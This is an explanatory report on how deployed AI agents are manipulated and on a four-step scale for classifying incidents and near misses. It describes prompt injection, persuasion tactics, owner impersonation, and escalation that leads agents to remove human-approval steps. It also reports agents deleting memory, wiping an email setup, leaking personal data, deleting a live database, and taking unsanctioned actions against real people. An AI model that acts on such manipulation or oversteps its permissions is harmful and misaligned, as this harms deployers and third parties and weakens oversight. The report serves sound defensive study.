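# Reporting manipulation incidents and near misses in deployed AI agents

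## What does it mean to talk an AI agent into a harmful action?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software. Businesses use agents to buy supplies, pay invoices, answer customers and adjust equipment. An agent takes its direction from text, so anyone who can put text in front of it has some chance of steering it. A fraudster can use much the same tactics as he would on a new employee: lying, applying pressure or impersonating someone with authority. Security specialists call these tactics social engineering when the target is a person. Social manipulation of an agent is deceptive or pressuring communication that gets the agent to act against the instructions or interests of its deployer, the organisation that put it to work. The deployer is often a different firm from the developer, which trained the model or built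 the agent.

### How an agent works

An AI agent has a language model at its centre, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot pay anybody by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the parts around the model. The system prompt holds standing instructions, such as to handle purchasing and pay only approved suppliers. Tools are the outside programs and accounts the agent can use, such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank account. Scaffolding is ordinary code that carries text between the model, the user and the tools.

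These parts run in a loop. The scaffolding combines the system prompt, the current task and whatever has happened so far into one long text, called the context, and the model continues it. If the continuation contains a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as opening an inbox or sending a payment, the scaffolding passes the request on and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions that the scaffolding adds to the context, so a false statement saved in one session can still affect a payment days later.

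The loop accounts for much of the difference between an agent and a simpler AI system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure in a simpler system may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent's failure unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory. The ordered record of these events is the agent's trajectory.

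Permissions determine which tool calls go through and for what amounts, and they limit how much harm an agent can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

### Why a claim in text is hard to check

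Older software had a version of this problem that was easier to fix. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this properly with parameterised queries, which make the database treat form input as data and never as a command. David C sees no equivalent fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they were legitimate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as orders and the rest as information. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because someone who lacks its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. In a post the same month, quoted by Fortune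 (2025), OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Developers try to restore the missing boundary by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user, the user outranks the conversation history, and the history outranks anything a tool returns. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) shows why this ordering is awkward to apply. Suppose the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next product comes out. The email is just data if the user has asked the agent to summarize new mail, but if the user has asked it to answer new mail, the same email becomes a request to act on that conflicts with the system prompt. Developers therefore can't label all incoming email as data in advance.

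Models also follow the ranking of instructions inconsistently. Kariyappa and Suh used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and later asked it for a reply in French. It obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time with one exchange inserted into the conversation and never with eight, although it detected the conflict almost perfectly when that was its only task. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a memory note. When an operator policy at the start of the context conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model usually followed the later lines, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict flagged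 or hedged it. The conflicts were over matters like how to capitalise a field name, so I would not assume the same rates for payments, but a deployer should not count on the agent to mention contradictory instructions.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from the label attached to it. This is partly why AI agents can be talked into harmful actions.

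Even a model that kept the ranking perfectly could not always tell whether a claim of authority was true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no command to override anything. The right response depends on whether the department head did approve, which the email cannot establish. To test whether existing filters help, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed authority in one version and was neutral in the other. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little unfair to the detectors, since the emails did not include the information they would have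 needed about what the user had actually authorised.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's formal argument concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. Suppose that in one a supplier really has changed banks, and in the other a fraudster falsely says so. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability *p* and turns away the honest supplier with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Avoiding this tradeoff requires evidence that makes the two situations look different, such as a call to the phone number already on file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not claim to have proved that indistinguishable pairs always exist, which depends on what a given agent can verify, but they expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

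### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this invented case, a pump manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that can read email, edit supplier records and release payments of up to €50,000. Over two days, the agent receives three emails from someone posing as the new finance lead at a supplier. The sender cites a real order number and says that production will stop unless the manufacturer pays an invoice to a new account. The agent changes the account in the supplier's record and releases €48,000. The bank's payee-name check, which compares the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account, holds the payment, and a clerk cancels it.

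The false identity and the story about production make up the pretext, the fiction that the manipulation relies on. The pretext included a genuine order number, but this showed only that the sender had obtained the number, not that he worked for the supplier. The agent had permission to take both harmful steps, the edit and the payment.

In a trial described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a test agent did something close to this. It read an email in which a Maria Garcia asked for an update to her bank account, searched the staff spreadsheet for her and found no entry. It then added a new row with the account number from the email, although a payroll clerk might have taken the missing entry as a warning.

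Other agents have resisted manipulation. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent declined every kind of injected instruction that a non-owner tried, including fake configuration commands and instructions inside images. In a separate case, an agent refused to help forge an email's sender address, however the tester reframed the request. The researchers caution that other phrasings or later models might give different results. Agents resist manipulation inconsistently, so a run of refusals gives a deployer only limited evidence of how an agent will handle the next attempt.

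### Four routes to the same wrong payment

A payment record that shows €48,000 going to the wrong account says little about why it went there.

Talking an AI agent into a harmful action could mean social manipulation, in which someone corresponds with the agent and persuades it with a pretext. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such attacks in simulated applications, defines this strictly. The attacker knows some things about the user and can send messages from outside, but cannot alter the system prompt or plant instructions in tool outputs. Any payment the agent makes is therefore its own decision, made under pressure from the conversation.

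Prompt injection doesn't require a conversation with the agent. An attacker might hide an instruction in an invoice file for any agent that reads it to replace the account number.

Misuse is a harmful request from someone with the right to give the agent instructions. A purchasing manager could tell the agent to pay an account that he controls. The agent would be correct about who was asking, and no amount of checking the sender's identity would help, whereas a rule that a second person must approve new accounts might. (If the manager also invents a story to get past the agent's instructions, the case is misuse and social manipulation at once.)

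The last possibility is that nobody tried to manipulate the agent and it made an error, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names. Ezell and colleagues mention a real case of this, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system and left it unusable.

The boundary between social manipulation and prompt injection is blurred, and the purchasing agent's case has features of both. The sender of the three emails used a false identity, but the emails were also outside material that the agent read through a tool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection broadly, as instructions in external content intended to make the model do something the user did not ask for, and adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One attack email from 2025 was written as a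 routine follow-up on a restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation; it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further and classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

I think merging false stories and injected commands entirely would hide a useful distinction, because an agent that resists one may not resist the other. When He and colleagues added injected commands to their conversations, attackers' success rate on the Chinese-language tasks rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus-4.6. An incident can be classified by which of the two led the agent to act. If an email contains both and nobody can tell which one did, the record should include both.

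### When harm makes it an incident

The most widely used definitions sort these events by outcome and leave the cause open. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote them for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, after what *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own account, puts at more than 18 months of deliberation. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

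- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event or circumstance is an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", even if none of these harms has happened yet.

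Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, and they count misuse, intentional or not, as use. All four routes to the wrong payment can therefore lead to an AI incident. If the €48,000 had reached the fraudster and stayed there, the event at the pump manufacturer would have been an AI incident. Because the bank held the payment, it is a hazard, the category in which they place near misses. That category also includes a weakness in an agent's design that nobody has yet exploited. A near miss in the narrower sense is a manipulation that changed what the agent did or tried to do, with no harm found.

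The two outcomes differed because of a barrier outside the agent. A barrier is anything that can stop a wrong action from causing harm. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it caps the refunds instead of relying on the worker to catch every lie.

A report on the purchasing agent's case therefore needs to cover what the sender said, what the agent did, and what prevented the harm or could have allowed it. Over three emails and two days, the sender claimed a role at a real supplier, cited a real order and threatened a stoppage. The agent changed a supplier's account and released €48,000. The bank's name check and the clerk prevented the harm. The €50,000 limit, which the manufacturer may well have thought of as its safeguard, did not stop the payment because the amount was below it.

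## How are agents persuaded, and which details of the exchange matter?

A record of the three emails to the hypothetical purchasing agent does not by itself show which part of them persuaded the agent. Experiments can provide better evidence, because a researcher can change one part of a message and keep the rest the same.

Before acting on a request, an agent has to judge who is asking, whether that person may ask for this, whether the stated reasons are true, and whether the action is in proportion to them. Each tactic below causes at least one of these judgements to fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents that had live email and chat accounts. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper attributes many of the failures to the agents' lack of a stable representation of whom they served and what they owed to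 everyone else. As a result, they tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The researchers were looking for failures that can happen, so their cases don't show how often failures occur.

### Persuasion with the rest of the message held constant

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasion tactics under seven principles. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. According to Fortune (2025), they asked the model either to insult a researcher or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a legal drug. The model complied about 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% with it.

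Those figures no longer describe current models. GPT-4o mini is small and does not reason before it answers, and an insult is a mild request. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Compliance rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

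| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | a famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | an easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | a favour that had cost more effort | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | a sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | a claim that many others do the same | 57% | 76% |
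| Unity | a family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the tactics, because Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depended a good deal on how they worded the principle. The baselines also partly reflect the study's design, since the team chose substances that the models explained only some of the time. The models only wrote answers and had no payments to release, so the table doesn't show how often an agent would pay a fraudster. The study is still the cleanest evidence available that wording alone changes what a model will do.

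Reasoning helped less against persuasion than a deployer might hope. Persuasion still raised compliance, even though the models sometimes identified flattery in their reasoning traces, the text they write while working out an answer.

### Claimed identity and authority

A claimed identity can make a model more likely to comply even when that identity doesn't entitle the person to what they ask for. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that in one comparison from the 2026 experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave instructions for making a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% of the time when a sister did.

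The claim that persuades an agent with real permissions is usually about who is in charge. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed the display name on a chat account to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher had already been asking for other people's data, the agent checked the account's permanent ID, saw that it was not the owner's, and refused. The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. This time the agent inferred ownership from the name and tone, deleted its own memory and configuration files on request, and accepted a change of administrator. Several other researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before someone found this gap.

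The agent had a sound method for checking identity but used it in only one of the two places. The model and the false name were the same when the agent refused and when it complied. In a case like the purchasing agent's, it would therefore matter whether the supposed finance lead wrote in an existing thread with the supplier or started a new one.

Agents can also resist manipulation on equally weak grounds. Another researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that a thief now controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents refused. They had messaged the owner's chat account to ask whether it was genuine, and took the reply of "yes" as confirmation of their suspicion, although a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. By this report's definitions, the event was an attempt because the agents resisted, but they would also have refused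 a real owner who had lost his accounts.

### Urgency

In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who had no authority over an agent asked it for help with some emails. He rejected each solution it offered and accused it of breaching his privacy, and it apologised. He then said time was running out and specified the file he wanted. The agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

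The researcher sent a second agent a request that cited an invented project and a deadline. The agent refused when he asked directly for a Social Security number contained in an email. When he asked for the whole email, it forwarded the number along with bank details and medical information. The agent seems to have checked whether the request looked sensitive, but not whether he had any right to the mailbox.

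It is unclear how much the deadlines mattered in the two cases, because each came with a plausible task, and the first also came with an accusation. In the controlled experiment, a time limit alone raised compliance only from 54% to 63%. Urgency may work mainly by discouraging a check that the agent was already unlikely to make, but none of these studies tested that directly on an agent with tools.

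### Small requests that grow

An agent that refuses a harmful request may carry it out after several harmless ones. This tactic relies on the principle of commitment, which produced the largest rise in the table above. But some of that rise may come from having related technical material already in the context. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control contains only the request, while the persuasive version also contains the model's full answer to a related question.

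Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested gradual escalation on agents that could list, read and overwrite files. Their benchmark consists of 157 scenarios in simulated offices, where every change persists into the next request. In one scenario the agent explains a company's policy for releasing AI models and makes a legitimate correction to it. The user then mentions that an executive wants a release by Friday, and in the next message asks the agent to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval. They scored only the file, so an agent that voiced concern but made the edit still failed.

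Across nine models, the agents left the file in the unsafe state in 44.4% of 1,403 scored requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often, at 92.9%. In another 278 of these requests, it was unclear from the scoring whether the result was unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues count these as resisted, so 44.4% is a conservative estimate. It would rise to 64% if all of them were unsafe.

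GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 23.1% of cases overall but in 72% of the scenarios that escalated slowly. When requests escalate slowly, each one looks like the next step of work already under way, so the agent evaluates that step and misses where the steps have led.

Bisconti and colleagues found lower failure rates when the harmful request came first than when it came between the third and tenth messages. It is unclear whether the build-up itself caused the difference, because the early and late requests belonged to different scenarios, with different files and stakes. The benchmark does not include the comparison that would settle this, which is the same harmful request with and without the build-up.

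The user in these scenarios is an employee the agent is supposed to obey, so many of the scenarios count as misuse under the definitions given earlier. An outsider could use the same tactic, for instance by asking a purchasing agent to correct a supplier's contact name a few days before asking it to change the supplier's bank account.

### Invented rules and documents

A false rule can be more useful to a manipulator than a false request, because the agent may keep applying it without further persuasion. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher with no authority over an agent proposed that they write a constitution for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added special days on which the agent was to behave in particular ways, and a table of banned members. After a reminder to consult the document, the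 agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also enforced the bans at the researcher's request, removing people from the server.

The agent never established who was entitled to make rules for the server, and it did not notice that the text had changed since the agent agreed to it. The message just before the attempted shutdowns contained only a question about what day it was and a suggestion to look at the constitution. Someone who read only that message would have found nothing wrong with it.

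Some of the office scenarios in *Boiling the Frog* also give the agent false background information. This was the most effective mechanism tested on Devstral 2512, a mid-ranking model. The model made the unsafe change in 73% of these scenarios, compared with 25% of scenarios that gradually widened its task.

### Sympathy and guilt

The clearest case of persuasion through guilt, in *Agents of Chaos*, began when an agent made a real mistake by publishing a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained. The agent apologised and offered to redact his name, which would probably have been a reasonable remedy, but he rejected that offer and each one after it. As the exchange went on, the agent deleted names and research descriptions from its memory, showed him the record of those deletions, and agreed to leave the server. It then stopped serving other users until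 its owner told it to stay.

The agent had no way to judge when it had done enough, so each rejection led to a bigger concession. But it refused to delete its whole memory file, even in return for forgiveness. The researchers suspect that the tactic worked because of training the agent to be helpful and responsive to distress, though they did not test this.

A related case shows that asking for confirmation can be useless if the agent asks the wrong person. A researcher told an agent a secret by email and then wanted the email deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, and after repeated pressure it suggested resetting its whole email account. It asked her twice to confirm, and she did. It then wiped its local email setup, which belonged to its owner, without asking the owner. The secret remained readable on the email provider's website.

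None of these controlled experiments isolates guilt. The closest tactics Meincke and colleagues tested were praise and returned favours, each of which raised compliance by seven percentage points. Repeatedly rejecting an agent's offers over an hour is a different kind of pressure from one line of praise, and could well be stronger.

### False social proof

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined how manipulative business descriptions affect AI agents that shop. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay. One business in the test used its description to manipulate customers' agents, through one of the following: false credentials, invented reviews and customer numbers, frightening claims about competitors, or one of two forms of prompt injection.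 In a control version, its description was honest. The researchers measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that the manipulative business received over five runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger prompt injection shifted some of Gemini's payments. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulator after a prompt injection. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two small models.

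These are 2025 models, so their scores are dated. The finding that the newer and larger models were largely no longer swayed by fake reviews should be read with care, because in the later experiment on three reasoning models, a claim that many others do the same raised compliance from 57% to 76%. The two results are compatible, since a shopping agent can compare a boast with rival offers, while a model told what students commonly do has nothing to compare the claim with. In both settings, the model errs when it treats an interested party's statement as independent evidence.

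Agents in the same market also favored the first offer they received, picking it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never picking the third. Honest sellers could exploit this by replying quickly, and a fraudulent supplier may gain more from a quick reply than from inventing testimonials.

### Messages relayed by another agent

When an agent receives a message through another agent, it may judge the message by the trustworthiness of the agent that relayed it rather than that of the original source. The agent with the false constitution sent the link to a second agent and explained its purpose without being asked. In a different test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner reported an emergency involving a nonexistent dangerous man. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. Recipients saw a warning from an agent they knew, with no sign that it came from an impostor.

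Agents can also usefully warn each other. One of the two Claude agents in *Agents of Chaos* had refused to move a file for a researcher, and the other had complied. When they compared notes, the first warned that the researcher was trying the same sequence of requests on both of them, and the second said it would stop. But agreement between agents is weak evidence if both rely on the same check. For example, the pair that confirmed their owner's identity through his possibly stolen account also congratulated each other on catching the fraud.

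All of this evidence comes from single cases. A proper test would give an agent the same false message once directly from its source and once relayed by a colleague.

### Agents that ran a real shop

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop with real money in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into numerous discount codes over the office chat, and it gave some goods away. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were employees. The agent agreed and said it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. It could recognise the mistake when someone described it, but did not apply the lesson to later requests.

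A successor ran in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, which reported in December 2025 that the shop had lost hundreds of dollars. By then a second agent, acting as chief executive, supervised the one running the shop. A reporter fabricated board minutes that suspended the supervisor's authority. The shop agent passed them to the supervisor, which accepted them after some resistance, and the stock became free. The exchange involved a false document, a false claim of authority and a relay between agents. The loss was real, but the victims had invited the journalists to try to manipulate the agents, so the case shows that such manipulation can work but is little evidence of how often criminals succeed.

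Documented frauds of this kind seem to be rare so far. Pustozerova and colleagues note that there is far more research on attacks against AI than evidence of operational incidents, and that attackers still prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Agents have also failed more damagingly without anyone manipulating them. Bisconti and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and companies during a freeze on changes.

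### Details shown to change the outcome

The choice of model makes the largest difference measured on identical scenarios. In *Boiling the Frog*, the rate of unsafe changes ranged from 20.5% to 92.9% across models. The software around the model also matters, but less predictably. Bisconti and colleagues moved some of the models from their own simple setup into commercial agent software. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1% unsafe changes to 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex, but it also hardly ever made the harmless edits that users asked for, so the improvement was mostly due to inactivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose slightly in Claude Code, from 20.5% to 24.4%. A report that says only "a Claude agent" or "a GPT agent" would leave out the specific model and the software, both of which affect the result.

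At least for models that only answer in text, there is also solid evidence that the wording of the message matters, including the identity the sender claims and whether an easier request came first. For shopping agents, the evidence is also solid that the order in which offers arrive matters.

The channel and the way a request is framed may also matter, but the evidence for each is a single comparison. An agent rejected someone posing as its owner in one channel but obeyed him in another. An agent refused to give out a number when asked for it directly but released the email that contained it. Neither comparison was large enough to show how common the effect is. Both details are easy to record, and a deployer could act on either.

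The kind of action requested probably matters too. In scenarios that involved loosening human control over an AI system, such as removing an approval step, the nine models made the unsafe change 93.3% of the time, and every model made it at least 70% of the time. In scenarios about cyberattacks, the rates ranged from 25% to 62%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models harder against the more obvious dangers, while editing an approval rule looks like routine administration. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this is an inference. It should concern anyone whose agent can edit supplier records or equipment settings, where harmful changes also look routine.

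Several other details plausibly matter, but this is unproven. They include the number of messages and the time between them, the use of guilt, a deadline imposed on an agent with real tools, and whether another agent relayed the request. The effect of combining tactics is perhaps the most important unknown. Meincke and colleagues tested each principle separately, but most of the successful manipulations of live agents combined several, often after earlier attempts had failed. An incident report that records only the most striking tactic could therefore omit the one that worked.

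## When is a manipulation a near miss and when is it an incident?

A deployer can't judge how serious an outcome was just from knowing which tactic worked on the agent. The OECD's category of hazard is too broad to help much, since it covers both a payment that a bank stopped at the last moment and a design flaw that nobody has exploited, and a deployer would respond very differently to each. A scale with more levels helps, as long as people can apply it from records without guessing what the agent or the fraudster was thinking.

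### A scale with four steps

The scale below is original to this reference, and no standards body has adopted it. It combines the OECD's distinction between harm and potential harm with near-miss practices from cybersecurity and process safety.

| Step | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent resisted the manipulation | Attempt |
| 2 | The agent complied, but a barrier stopped the action | Near miss |
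| 3 | The action took effect, but nobody has found any harm | Near miss |
| 4 | A real party suffered a real consequence | Realised incident |

An agent has moved past step 1 once the manipulation changes what it does. An agent that voices doubts but makes the tool call anyway has complied. Partial compliance also counts. Suppose a purchasing agent refuses to pay a new account but, to be helpful, updates the supplier's phone number on file. A clerk who later calls that number to check the next request will reach the fraudster.

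Steps 2 and 3 are both near misses, but they need different follow-up. If the action was stopped, there may be nothing to undo, but if it took effect, someone has to find what it changed and reverse it before the change causes harm.

One manipulation often produces several actions that end at different steps. The simplest rule is to record a step for each action and give the whole event the highest step reached.

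The scale also needs a definition of harm. For money, a reasonable test is whether its owner lost control of it. Disclosing personal or confidential information to someone with no right to it is already harm, because nobody can take it back. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent forwarded an email containing bank details and medical information. In a business, that would have been a realised incident even if the recipient never used the information.

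Security teams may classify a manipulation as an incident sooner. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes harm in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and data loses its integrity when someone alters it improperly. By that test, a changed account number in a supplier's record is already harm, but on the four-step scale it is a near miss until somebody suffers as a result. The security team could therefore log an incident while the finance department logs the same event as a near miss, which is a good reason to record the actions and their effects as well as the category.

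### Three endings for the same payment

The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent did two harmful things. It released €48,000, but the bank held the payment and a clerk cancelled it, so the payment ended at step 2. It also changed the account number in the supplier's record, and nothing stopped that, so the edit ended at step 3. The event as a whole is a near miss at step 3. Cancelling the payment did not restore the old account number, and until someone does, the agent could pay the fraudster for the next genuine invoice.

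Now suppose that the bank does not compare names. The €48,000 reaches the fraudster's account, and four days later the bank recovers all of it. On the scale this is a realised incident, not a near miss, even though the manufacturer ends up no poorer. The manufacturer lost control of the money and got it back only because the fraudster was slow to withdraw it. The record can show the recovery separately, with a net loss of zero. If recovery changed the category, the classification would depend on how quickly the fraudster emptied the account, which has nothing to do with the agent or the manufacturer's safeguards.

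If the money never comes back, the event is a realised incident with a loss of €48,000. If the invoice was for goods that the real supplier had delivered, the supplier may be a second victim, because it is still waiting for its money.

The agent behaved identically in all three versions, so an engineer who wants to fix it should take the near miss as seriously as the loss. An insurer adding up claims has reason to care mainly about the loss.

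### Why no harm followed

The step on the scale depends partly on luck, so a report should separately record whether a planned barrier, an alert person or chance prevented the harm. A planned barrier is something an organisation had put in place to stop this kind of action. An alert person is someone who noticed a problem that no procedure required them to look for. As an example of chance, suppose the agent tries to release the payment but its login to the bank expired that morning. The payment fails, and the event is a near miss at step 2. But the manufacturer has no protection it can rely on, because the same request might succeed once someone renews the login.

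More than one reason can apply. The payee-name check in the original story was a planned barrier, though the bank planned it, not the manufacturer. The clerk's part is harder to classify because it depends on why the clerk cancelled the payment. The clerk may have been following a procedure to cancel every payment the bank holds, or may have read the three emails and become suspicious. In the second case, an alert person stopped the payment, and the manufacturer can't assume that the next clerk would do the same.

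Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real sort near misses in cybersecurity in a related way, by whether a human or a system kept the event from becoming an incident, and whether it did so actively or passively.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A bank employee questions a misspelt payment instruction | An employee believes a phishing email but forgets to answer it |
| System | Antivirus software isolates a virus | An attack fails because the target computer never installed the update that the malware needs |

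In 2016, attackers tried to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment messages. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that one message spelled "foundation" as "fandation" and asked about it. According to van Steen and colleagues, the question led to the discovery of the fraud and prevented further losses of about $850–870 million. Other payments had already gone through, so the theft was a realised incident overall, even though some of its payments were near misses. A report that gave only the overall category would omit the near misses, which are the most useful part of the case.

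In the passive categories, nobody acted to stop the manipulation. Van Steen and colleagues still want organisations to study these cases, because a firm that looked only at visible interventions would never learn how often it escaped harm because someone was busy or a computer was outdated. They also warn that such escapes can create a false sense of security. They suggest starting with the active near misses, since it is easier to monitor and encourage something people do than something they happen not to do.

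*Close Calls in Cyberspace* uses categories that don't map neatly onto the reasons above. It classes an employee who refuses to bypass a second sign-off, despite pressure, as a passive human near miss. But the sign-off is a planned barrier, and refusing to give in to pressure seems fairly active. It also counts an employee who recognises and deletes a phishing email as a near miss, whereas an agent that did the same would have resisted, making the event an attempt. The paper is a work in progress that illustrates its categories with examples but does not test whether two analysts would sort the same events in the same way. For now, its two axes are more useful as questions for an investigator to ask than as categories for statistics.

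### An alarm limit and an independent trip

Factories have long had to count events in which a safety device worked. In another invented case, an agent at a plant adjusts the settings of a large pump. An alarm sounds if the pump's vibration reaches 7 millimetres per second. A separate automatic shutdown, called a trip, stops the pump at 11, and the agent cannot change it. Someone posing as the manufacturer's service engineer tells the agent that a faulty sensor is causing false alarms and asks it to raise the alarm limit to 12 until he can visit. The agent does so. Two days later a bearing begins to fail. The vibration passes 7 without an alarm, and the trip stops the pump at 11, before it breaks.

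The change to the alarm limit took effect and the trip prevented the damage, so this is a near miss at step 3, with a planned barrier as the reason no damage occurred. The plant lost a few hours of production, which is arguably a real consequence, but the scale records the ordinary disruption caused by a working barrier without counting it as harm. Otherwise almost every stopped action would become an incident, even if it only meant a clerk spent ten minutes cancelling a payment. But if the pump had supplied a town with drinking water and the taps had run dry, people outside the plant would have suffered, and the event would be a realised incident.

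Process-safety engineers, who try to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, have a standard place for the trip in their statistics. The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes Recommended Practice 754, a guide to safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. It first appeared in 2010, and Inspectioneering, a trade publication, dates the third edition to August 2021. The guide sorts indicators into four tiers:

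- Tier 1 counts the releases of material with the most serious consequences.
- Tier 2 counts releases with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 counts events that challenged the plant's barriers but stopped short of those consequences.
- Tier 4 measures how well the plant carries out its own safety routines.

In its slides on the guide, API lists typical Tier 3 indicators that include operation outside safe limits and demands on safety systems, which are occasions when a safety system has to act. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, treats Tier 3 as the near-miss tier, and an older edition of its *Process Safety Metrics* gives challenges to protection layers as an example of a near miss.

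Counting demands has a practical advantage over asking people to report near misses, because the equipment logs the trip whether or not anyone realises an impostor was involved, and nobody has to admit to a mistake. An engineer who investigates why the pump tripped before the alarm sounded will find the new limit, and then the conversation that led to it. A deployer of purchasing agents could also count demands, such as payments the bank held, tool calls that exceeded a permission limit, and requests a human approver turned down.

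But a typing error can set off a payee-name check just as fraud can, so deployers can learn little about manipulation from a count of demands until someone investigates them. The count also leaves out actions that meet no barrier. The raised alarm limit produced no demand for two days, and the edit to the supplier's record produced none at all. Deployers therefore need a log of changes as well.

The counts would also be hard to compare between organisations. Inspectioneering notes that Tiers 1 and 2 suit nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use at individual sites. A plant with more sensitive trips will record more demands than an equally safe neighbour, and the same presumably holds for a company with stricter payment checks.

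### A case in which the agent manipulated a person

In July 2026 an agent tried to talk a human into a harmful action, the reverse of the cases so far. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

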